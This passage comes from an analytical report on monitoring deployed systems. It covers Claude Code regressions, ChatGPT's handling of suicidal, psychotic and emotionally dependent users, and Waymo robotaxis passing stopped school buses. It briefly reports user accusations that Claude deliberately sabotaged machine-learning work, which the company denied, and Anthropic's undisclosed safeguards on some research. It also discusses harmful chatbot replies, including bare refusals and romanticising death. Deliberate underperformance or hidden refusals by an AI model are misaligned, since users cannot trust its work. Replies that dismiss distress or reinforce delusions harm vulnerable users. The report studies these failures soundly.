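The short-answer instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests. Only a broader set of evaluations, run with individual lines of the prompt removed, revealed a 3% drop on one test. By Marginlab's thresholds, a three-point drop would be indistinguishable from noise with 350 tasks but detectable with 1,400.

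Continuous tests of the model through the API could not have found these problems, because they arose in Claude Code's settings, prompt and handling of past reasoning. Tests need to cover the application as well as the servers. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the exact public version, to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release more gradually any changes that might make Claude less capable.

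Users' suspicions have continued. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 some developers accused Claude of deliberately sabotaging machine-learning projects. One compared a model trained with Claude's help for 24,000 steps to one that Google's Gemini had trained for 4,000, but a single comparison can't distinguish sabotage from ordinary mistakes. Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. But he acknowledged that for the first two days after releasing its Fable 5 model in June, Anthropic had applied safeguards to some language-model research that users couldn't see. Hidden safeguards make complaints harder to investigate, because a user who gets a poor answer can't tell a fault from a deliberate restriction.

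## ChatGPT conversations about suicide, psychosis and dependence

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates about ChatGPT conversations in which users show signs of suicidal intent, psychosis or mania, or unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, for example in delusions. Mania is a state of extreme energy and confidence in which people may take dangerous risks. OpenAI tried to measure how often such conversations happen, how often ChatGPT handles them badly, and whether a retrained model does better. These conversations are much rarer than the fault Anthropic had trouble detecting, which affected 0.8% of requests.

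### The Raine lawsuit

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had killed himself that spring. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and coached him towards suicide. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI later replied in court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

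The number of referrals doesn't show whether ChatGPT behaved safely. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then break its own rules many messages later. The classifiers that block dangerous content had also let some through, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. Earlier that month, OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o, the model behind the flattery incident, sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependence.

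### What OpenAI changed

| Date | Measure | Type |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Reminders to take a break during long sessions | Quick mitigation |
| September 2025 | Parental controls, with an alert to parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress | Quick mitigation |
| September 2025 | Routing of sensitive messages to another model | Quick mitigation |
| By 27 October 2025 | Wider access to crisis lines | Quick mitigation |
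| 3 October 2025 | Retrained default model | Structural change |
| 27 October 2025 | Emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies added to the standard tests for new models | Structural change |
| May 2026 | Trusted Contact, which can alert a person chosen by an adult user | Quick mitigation |
| May 2026 | Notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, and training to use them | Structural change |

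Parental controls took weeks to build, which is quick only compared with retraining. They count as a mitigation because they don't change the model's replies to most users. Crisis-line messages are a borderline case because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to give the number of a local line, such as 988 in the US or Samaritans in the UK, but adding a number doesn't correct the rest of a bad reply.

When software detects signs of acute distress in a message, it routes that message to a different model. Later messages can go back to the model the user chose. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced the plan on 2 September, explaining that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, follow safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI was testing the routing by 28 September. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Nick Turley as saying that ChatGPT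 would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Routing can protect users of an old model without retraining it. It fails if the software does not detect the distress, or if the second model is no better than the first. In its tests for GPT-5.1, OpenAI gave difficult prompts to several versions of GPT-5 and measured the share of replies that did not violate its policies. On prompts expressing an intent to self-harm, the reasoning model scored 96% and the August default 89%, so routing made sense. On prompts with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the reasoning model scored 47%, the August default 25% and the retrained October default 94%. After 3 October, moving such a message from the default to the ordinary reasoning model would have made a policy violation more likely. OpenAI may have avoided this, since Turley mentioned a GPT-5 model designed for sensitive topics as another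 destination. Still, a team that improves a model should recheck the mitigations meant to compensate for its weaknesses.

In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users between models. Storyboard18 reported that the change also ended the routing of sensitive conversations, and that OpenAI considered the new GPT-5.2 Instant good enough to handle them. Gizmodo pointed out that the change saved money.

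### From a criterion to a grader

Counting how often ChatGPT responds unsafely to users with delusions requires definitions of a delusion and a safe response. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, that list the signs of each kind of sensitive conversation and the replies the company does and doesn't want. OpenAI wrote the guides and asked outside experts to review them. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the wider project by writing ideal replies, rating the models' replies or advising on the approach.

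In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to take his fear seriously, tell him plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggest people he could talk to. ChatGPT would fail if it speculated about who was flying the aircraft, even if it did so kindly.

To turn such a guide into an automatic grader, developers typically ask clinicians to label a few hundred replies and then instruct a language model to apply the same guide. They compare the model's labels with the clinicians' on replies it hasn't seen and correct the instructions where the model makes mistakes. Measuring live traffic takes two graders. One finds the conversations that show signs of distress, and its errors distort the estimated number of people in distress. The other judges ChatGPT's replies in those conversations, so its errors distort the failure rate.

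The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, and some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two clinicians who each approved half of all replies at random would agree 50% of the time, and two who each approved 80% at random would agree 68% of the time. Agreement of 74% would be moderate if clinicians approved half of replies, but little better than chance if they approved 80%. OpenAI called the reliability "fair" but didn't publish the share of replies that clinicians approved. Developers should check a grader against the joint verdict of several clinicians, because a grader that closely matches one clinician could be copying that person's habits.

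Some failures can't be seen in a single reply. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) builds test scenarios by pairing a mental health condition with something the user wants from the chatbot. In one scenario, a simulated user with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks for reassurance every time anxiety rises. Each comforting answer may look fine to a grader, but together the answers make the chatbot part of the user's compulsion.

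### The October 2025 figures

OpenAI estimated how many weekly users fall into each category. The Decoder put the number of weekly users at about 800 million, which gives these totals:

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

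Some people appear in more than one row, so the total number of people is below 2.96 million. The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs, while the user figure counts only explicit ones. OpenAI identified these signs in text and did not diagnose anyone. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share of users showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent had stayed the same, that would be about 1.35 million people each week.

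OpenAI also reported that the October model gave far fewer undesired replies. It measured the improvement in three ways:

| | Fall in live traffic | Fall according to clinicians | Automated test score, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

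The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5, so the results are only roughly comparable. On the automated test for emotional reliance, failures fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%. The clinicians, who read 507 replies on that subject, found a drop of 42%. Either the August model was much worse than GPT-4o at this, which seems unlikely, or the automated graders give credit for something that clinicians value less. The clinicians' figures deserve more trust, and they still show a real improvement.

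The live-traffic figures are harder to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the failure rates behind them. Suppose each of the 1.2 million people with suicidal intent received one important reply a week. A 65% fall would reduce the number of undesired replies from 120,000 to 42,000 a week if the initial failure rate was 10%, but from 12,000 to 4,200 if it was 1%. OpenAI also attributed the fall for suicide and self-harm to both the new model and "additional safeguards", so readers can't separate the effect of retraining from that of the quick mitigations.

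OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists a few side effects. On a test of short factual questions, the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%.

### How false alarms distort a rare rate

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real cases it catches, and its specificity is the share of other cases it correctly passes. Together they determine the rate that a team observes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

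Suppose a grader checks a million users, of whom 700 (0.07%) really show signs of psychosis or mania. The grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, which would be excellent for most purposes. It catches 630 of the 700, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, or about 999 people. In total it flags 1,629 users (0.163%), which is more than twice the true rate, and most of them are false alarms.

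If the team knows how accurate the grader is, it can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction is extremely sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. For the same observed rate of 0.163%:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated true rate | People among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.126% | 1 million |
| 99.90% | 0.070% | 560,000 |
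| 99.85% | 0.014% | 115,000 |

To measure a specificity of about 99.9% to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check about 15,000 ordinary users' conversations by hand. Counting by user requires the grader to be even more accurate on each message, because a person who sends 100 messages a week creates 100 chances of a false alarm. For that person, a specificity of 99.9% per user requires about 99.999% per message.

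It is usually easier for reviewers to read a sample of the flagged conversations. In the example, they would find that about 39% of the flags were correct, which lowers the estimate from 0.163% of users to 0.063%. That estimate leaves out the 70 people whom the grader missed. They are about one in 14,000 of the nearly one million unflagged users, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably include one or none. Reviewers can instead concentrate on conversations that the grader almost flagged. If they read one in ten of those, they count each missed case they find as ten.

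OpenAI warned in a footnote that detecting enough real cases means tolerating some false alarms, and that small differences in method could change its figures considerably. It did not publish the sensitivity or specificity of its graders. If the 0.07% is the share of users flagged, the specificity must be at least 99.93%, because otherwise false alarms alone would exceed that share. Even then, most of the flags could be false. The estimates are safest to read as orders of magnitude.

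Grader error can also understate progress. Suppose the true share of bad replies falls from 10% to 3%, and the grader catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The observed rate falls only from 13.5% to 7.6%, so a 70% reduction looks like a 44% reduction. As with GPT-5's sycophancy scores, grading can exaggerate progress too, because OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance.

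### Failures that never appear in a sample

Suppose clinicians read 1,000 randomly chosen replies to suicidal users and find none that is dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous replies is p, the chance of finding none in n independent replies is (1 − p)^n. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the largest p that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a sample of n contains no failures, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

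If a sample of 1,000 replies contains no dangerous ones, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous replies is 0.3%. With 1.2 million users showing suicidal intent each week and one important reply to each, there could still be as many as 3,600 dangerous replies a week. Because these users make up 0.15% of the total, the team would have to screen about 670,000 people at random to find 1,000 of them.

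The rule also depends on reviewers recognising every failure. If they catch only three in four failures, the limit rises from 3/n to 4/n. That adjustment seems reasonable given how often OpenAI's clinicians disagreed.

OpenAI avoids the shortage of cases by testing each model before release on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per category, selected because earlier models handled them badly. These tests produce enough failures to compare two models precisely. OpenAI repeatedly warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so a score of 92% doesn't mean that 8% of people with psychosis get a bad reply.

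### Later scores

OpenAI's tests have changed along with its models. In October 2025 it scored the August version of GPT-5 at 51% on emotional reliance. A few weeks later, in the tests for GPT-5.1, the same version scored 69%. The model was unchanged, so the difference must come from the test, the grader or chance, and only scores from the same table can safely be compared.

In the GPT-5.1 table, the new default model scored 88% on psychosis, mania and delusions, down from 94% for the October version, so its failure rate roughly doubled. OpenAI had by then made these tests part of its safety review before release, but it released GPT-5.1 despite this decline and the one in emotional reliance.

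In 2026 OpenAI added simulated conversations, in which another model plays a distressed user and reacts to what ChatGPT writes. Graders check every reply, not only the last. These tests address a weakness in long conversations that OpenAI had admitted in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August 2026 update, gives a self-harm score of 90.1% for the main new model, down from 96.7% for the previous default. OpenAI acknowledged that the decline was statistically significant but released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesired replies when it tried the model on real users. It promised to investigate the discrepancy.

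How reassuring that is depends on the size of the online trial, which OpenAI did not give. In a trial with 100,000 users on each model, about 150 users of each would show explicit suicidal intent in a week. If the old model gave a bad reply to 2% of its 150 users, that would be three people. A threefold increase, about what the simulations found, would make it nine, and a difference that small can easily arise by chance. Larger or longer trials would make such an increase easier to detect, as would replaying recent conversations before release, which OpenAI did for GPT-5.5.

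The same report contains OpenAI's first published tests for users under 18, almost a year after the company introduced parental controls. The main model scored 99% on self-harm but 81% on eating disorders, where its predecessor scored 64%.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a repair for another problem, which was that ChatGPT could not see warning signs from earlier conversations. Someone might mention suicide in one conversation and ask a seemingly harmless question in another. A separate model now writes short notes about serious risks, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time. OpenAI reports that safe responses in self-harm cases improved by 39% across conversations, and by 50% in long single conversations after related training. Graders rated the notes' factual accuracy 4.3 out of 5 on average, so some contain errors. A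 wrong note about a person's suicidal history could make ChatGPT needlessly guarded while the note is in use.

### Outside tests

OpenAI wrote the criteria, trained the model to meet them and graded the results. Its main answer to the objection that it judged its own work is the clinicians' ratings, but it also recruited the clinicians. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company's tests check only whether a model violated policy, and found no improvement in GPT-5.5's results on them.

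Independent results are mixed. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) simulated conversations based on real cases and found GPT-5 relatively strong among the four models tested. Across all four, the most common harmful replies played down the user's distress by treating a dangerous situation as manageable or even admirable. A smaller group of harmful replies repeated "I can't help with that", which a simple policy check might pass.

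*Beyond Simulations* (2026) found harmful replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm in 12% of cases for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. But in OpenAI's own self-harm tests, GPT-5.1's default model did slightly better than the October version of GPT-5. The two tests may have used different versions of GPT-5. *Beyond Simulations* also compared the models with Ash, a mental-health support chatbot whose developer benefits from the comparison, and found harmful replies from Ash in 0.4% of cases. OpenAI could help resolve the large disagreement over GPT-5.1 by letting outsiders run its tests.

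### Whether good replies help people

A grader can approve a reply that doesn't help the user. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental-health problems who had used chatbots for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to 89% of them, and nearly all of those people approved of the suggestion. The researchers did not detect a link between these suggestions and contacting a professional, but the sample was too small to rule out that the suggestions help considerably or do some harm.

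People were more likely to contact someone they trusted if the chatbot had suggested contacting a friend or relative. This fits the most common reason people gave for using a chatbot, that they didn't want to burden or worry anyone. Helping someone write a short message to a friend might do more for them than repeating a hotline number. OpenAI's desired replies encourage contact with other people, and its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more direct approach for adults who enrol.

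Participants reported similar benefits from chatbots whether or not they had been suicidal, but those who had been suicidal reported more harm. Among people with active suicidal thoughts, 67% said a chatbot had encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced a groundless belief, compared with 44% of the rest. The survey relied on participants' memories and covered all chatbots, not just ChatGPT. It also can't establish cause, because people in greater distress may have had riskier conversations.

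Varadarajan and colleagues write that no existing test of general-purpose chatbots has been shown to predict outcomes for high-risk users. OpenAI's publications on the 2025 update report on ChatGPT's replies but give no figures on what happened to users afterwards. To get such figures, researchers would have to recruit volunteers, link their conversations to later interviews or medical records, and follow enough people to detect differences in rare events.

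### When caution drives people away

Cautious chatbot replies can drive away the people they are meant to protect. In the same survey, participants ranked six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. On a scale where positive numbers favour crisis resources or a handover to a human, people without recent suicidal thoughts averaged +1.30, those with such thoughts +0.54, and those with at least two signs of high risk +0.07. Across all participants, 22% ranked immediate connection to a human first and 25% ranked it last. One participant feared that being admitted to hospital would leave her husband, who has Alzheimer's disease, without care.

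These preferences are about an imagined reply, and people in a crisis may need help they don't want. But someone who expects a handover may stop mentioning suicide, or move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. Monitoring would then record fewer sensitive conversations, which would look like an improvement even though nobody was safer.

OpenAI has taken some account of the risk that users in distress will leave. It trains ChatGPT to give as much help as it safely can instead of refusing outright. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. It also tested whether its safety notes made everyday chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference either way. But everyday chats include few people in distress, who are the most likely to leave, so the test doesn't show whether the notes drive them away.

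### The court cases

On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT harmed users' mental health, as reported in the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement, saying that initial filings often leave out important facts.

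One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, after the 2025 repairs. His family alleges that after he expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT romanticised death, continued the conversation and did not alert emergency services. If the account is accurate, ChatGPT failed in a way that OpenAI had tried to prevent, but one case can't show whether such failures have become rarer. Alerting emergency services would also have gone further than OpenAI's 2025 policy allowed, and further than many of the people surveyed would want.

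In October 2026 eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as the company's unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe. In the families' coordinated cases, a central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from the strict standards of product liability law. The families argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because OpenAI designed it to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

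## Waymo's robotaxi and stopped school buses

Robotaxis fail on public streets, where other people's cameras may record them, while OpenAI has to search private conversations for failures. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In autumn 2025 its cars repeatedly drove past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing and stop signs extended. Every US state forbids this because children may be crossing the road. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall in December, but the violations continued into 2026.

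### From the August release to the recall

Waymo later identified a fault introduced by a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. It explained the fault in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The August release caused a regression by changing how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could now wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path.

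On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its whole left side while students were getting off on the right. A local television station, WXIA, broadcast a video of it, according to Michigan Public (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, giving media reports as the reason. In its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA estimated that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

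Waymo's robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. By October the school district's cameras had recorded 12 violations, and on 29 October its lawyers asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in fines and fix the problem, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The next day a safety committee at Waymo approved a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule, which the company installed in stages between 5 and 17 November. Although it was delivered quickly, the hotfix was a structural change because it altered the faulty priority. A car should now stay stopped for a school bus even if the car seems to be in the way.

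Waymo wrote to Austin ISD on 5 November that software updates were in place, although installation had only begun that day. Five more violations followed within ten days. In one of them, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district described this incident in its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), and counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. A twentieth came on 1 December. The next day Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, which the company filed on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles.

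### What a software recall involves

In US law, a recall is the formal process for correcting a safety defect in vehicles already on the road. A manufacturer that finds such a defect must report it to NHTSA, notify owners and provide a free remedy. If the defect is in software, the remedy can be an update that doesn't require a trip to a workshop. A recall doesn't by itself take vehicles off the road.

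Waymo had finished installing its remedy 23 days before it filed the recall, so the filing did not change how the cars drove. Waymo also owned all the affected cars, so it had no customers or dealers to notify. The filing created a public record of the cause, the dates and the remedy, which NHTSA could later compare with what happened on the road. Waymo called the recall voluntary. NHTSA had not ordered it, but on 24 November the head of its defects office had asked whether Waymo planned to file one (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

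A recall can also cover a temporary measure. In May 2026, Waymo recalled software that might slow a car but not stop it when the lane ahead was flooded on a higher-speed road. All the affected cars had already received an "interim remedy", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### Violations after the update

The Austin cameras recorded further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. On 23 January the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends safety measures but doesn't regulate.

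The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the violation of 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

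The November update could not have prevented this, because it changed what a car does once it has recognised a school bus with active signals, and here a person told the car there was none. A repair would have to change how remote assistants see the scene, or prevent a stopped car from driving on because of one mistaken answer.

Some of the earlier violations may also have had other causes. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA links 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone recorded 19 violations by 14 November, so at least seven were not on Waymo's list. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, and any that happened before 20 August can't have come from that day's release. Engineers had found a real cause but might have mistaken it for the only one, as with the missing words in Claude's answers.

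Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, suggested a broader cause in The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026). She suspects that Waymo has been moving from separate modules with explicit safety rules towards a single model that learns from human driving. Waymo says it uses a mixture of the two. In its filing, Waymo blames a change in how the software predicts behaviour, but doesn't say whether that change was part of the shift Cummings describes.

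On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles. According to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully installed. The query could lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

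### Why the buses' cameras found the problem

Austin has had cameras on all 519 of its school buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The cameras record vehicles that pass while the stop arm is out, and the registered owner gets a fine by mail. Bus drivers had not reported the Waymo cars. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, district police discovered the pattern when they reviewed the video after the Atlanta incident.

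Waymo's own monitoring also picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus on 22 September and then drove on. The Atlanta incident happened the same day, but the filing doesn't give a city, so these may be two different buses. In October Waymo's engineers were already analysing an increase in such events. But before the company approved the hotfix, a television report had aired, a federal investigation had opened and the district's lawyers had sent a letter. It is unclear from the public record how soon Waymo would have acted without this outside attention.

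If Waymo searched its logs for cars that had passed a school bus with active signals, it could miss the violation of 12 January, because the log would contain a remote assistant's answer that the signals were off. The bus's own cameras can record a violation even when the car or its remote assistant misidentifies the signals.

Most of the known violations come from Austin, perhaps because its school buses are well equipped with cameras. The same failures could go uncounted in a city without such cameras.

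### The request to stop at school hours

In its letter of 20 November, the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. This would have been a quick mitigation, because Waymo already limits its cars to certain areas and conditions, called the operational design domain. It could have removed those hours from the domain without knowing why the cars were failing.

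Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and "respectfully declined to stop operating", according to the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Waymo argued that the fault had caused no collisions and that a car's sensors could still detect pedestrians while it passed a bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company also maintained that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

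The company relied mainly on its overall crash record. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, told the US Senate in February 2026 that its cars had been in ten times fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers over the same mileage in the same conditions (Shepardson 2026, *Waymo to defend self-driving safety record, warn on China*). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Waymo also claims a 92% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians. These comparisons are Waymo's own. Outsiders can check part of them because the company must report crashes to NHTSA, but the human rate for comparable driving is an estimate.

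If the record is even roughly right, it supports a serious argument against the pause, because some passengers would have travelled in human-driven cars instead, and human drivers injure more people. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. A 2025 survey cited by School Bus Fleet estimated that this happens about 39.3 million times in a US school year.

But a good overall safety record can hide a dangerous fault in one situation. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, before the August release, so much of that record comes from software without this fault. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence of safety. NHTSA attributed 61 deaths to illegal passing of school buses between 2000 and 2023, or about 2.5 a year. At 39.3 million illegal passes a year, that is roughly one death for every 15 million, so even careless human drivers would almost certainly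 make two dozen such passes without killing anyone.

Austin's citations don't show whether Waymo's cars were better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. The district had issued more than 6,700 citations to all drivers since August, and Waymo's 19 violations amount to about 0.3% of that number. Waymo's cars did better than average only if they made up more than 0.3% of the traffic that met stopped school buses, and neither Waymo nor the district has published that share.

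The district also compared Waymo with human drivers, about 98% of whom don't get a second citation after a first. This comparison is hard on Waymo, since one person meets far fewer school buses than a fleet does. The figure is more useful as a reminder that a fleet should be able to avoid repeat violations, because one correction can reach every car.

How much service Waymo would have lost depends on the version of the pause. Cummings said Waymo would have to give up only 45 minutes in the morning and 45 in the afternoon. The district's letter asked for eight hours and ten minutes a day, including both rush hours. A ban limited to the streets around schools would have disrupted service less, but buses also pick up children elsewhere along their routes. Waymo could have kept its cars off those routes at scheduled times or put safety drivers in the cars.

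Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that Waymo was gambling with children's lives and that "it is not their gamble to make". The children at the bus stops had not chosen to ride in a Waymo, and their school district had asked the company to stop. On 20 November, the update had been fully installed for only three days, so Waymo had little evidence from the road that it worked. Pausing until the winter holidays seems a reasonable way to have allowed time for testing, since the pause would have covered about three weeks of school and the dates of four later violations.

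The district's condition for ending the pause was less reasonable, because no driver can guarantee that they will never break the law. A pause also stops the collection of evidence from ordinary driving, much as a filter hides a model's bad answers. A better condition would have been a set number of correct stops in tests with parked buses and in runs with a safety driver. Waymo and the district worked together to collect data on different light patterns and conditions, but the cars kept running in the meantime.

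### Judging the fix by counts

A fair comparison needs the number of violations and the exposure, meaning the miles driven or the school buses encountered, before and after the update. Waymo hasn't published either kind of exposure for Austin. Weeks of school are a rough substitute. The following counts combine the district's letter with the date range in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* and the total of 24 violations that School Transportation News gives for mid-January:

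| Period | Approximate weeks of school | Recorded violations | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update (19 August to 4 November) | 11 | 14 | 1.3 |
| During installation (5 to 17 November) | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| After installation (18 November to mid-January) | 6 | 5 | 0.8 |

The weekly rate after installation was about 0.65 times the rate before the update, which looks like a fall of a third. With a violations before and b after, an approximate 95% interval for that ratio is:

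ratio × e^(±1.96 √(1/a + 1/b))

For 14 and 5 violations, the interval runs from about 0.24 to 1.8, so the true rate could have fallen by as much as three quarters or risen by as much as 80%. Sources also differ by one or two violations on the January total, which makes the comparison even less certain.

Small counts can still rule out a near-complete repair. If the update had prevented 90% of violations, fewer than one would have been expected in Austin in those six weeks, and the chance of five or more would have been about one in 800.

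These calculations assume that Waymo's driving in Austin stayed constant. If it drove twice as many miles after the update, the same counts would mean that violations per mile fell by about two thirds. The figure of two million miles a week covers the whole fleet, so it can't show how much Waymo drove in Austin. It can't be used to calculate a fleet-wide rate either, because NHTSA keeps the total number of violations confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

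Violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would be the best measure, since a car can't pass one illegally on a motorway. Waymo says its cars have thousands of such encounters a week, according to Education Week. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation would put the rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Waymo could produce useful evidence within weeks if someone checked the encounters without relying on how the car's software classified them.

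NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the update is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the robotaxis drove before and after it. The fault was widespread for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the update, and the period afterwards was much longer. For example, if there had been 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 15 in the next 27, most would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had halved. The later incidents do show that the problem persisted.

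Waymo's best evidence is its more recent statement, in November 2026, that it had received no school bus citations since March, which *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports. April to early November contains about 20 weeks of school. If Waymo's cars in Austin had continued to commit 0.8 violations a week, that city alone would have recorded about 16, and the chance of recording none would be less than one in a million. With no violations in 20 weeks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15 a week, nearly 90% below the rate before the update.

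Citation counts can miss violations, and the most recent citations may not have arrived yet. Nobody outside Waymo appears to have confirmed the claimed improvement. If it is real, it probably came from something Waymo did after the recall. Peña told the Senate in February that the company was developing further fixes and had already added some to its software. Waymo may also have changed its routes or its instructions to remote assistants. Without a public account of what Waymo changed, other operators can't tell which changes worked.

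## OpenAI's replay of real conversations to test the next model

Waymo's August 2025 release introduced a fault that was discovered only on public roads. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a way to look for such regressions in a chatbot before release. In this method, called deployment simulation, a candidate model answers messages from conversations people have already had with the deployed model. OpenAI counts how often the candidate misbehaves, treats the result as a forecast, and checks the forecast after release.

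OpenAI's existing tests on difficult conversations, which it calls Challenging Prompts, can't provide such a forecast because their failure rates don't represent ordinary use.

### How the replay works

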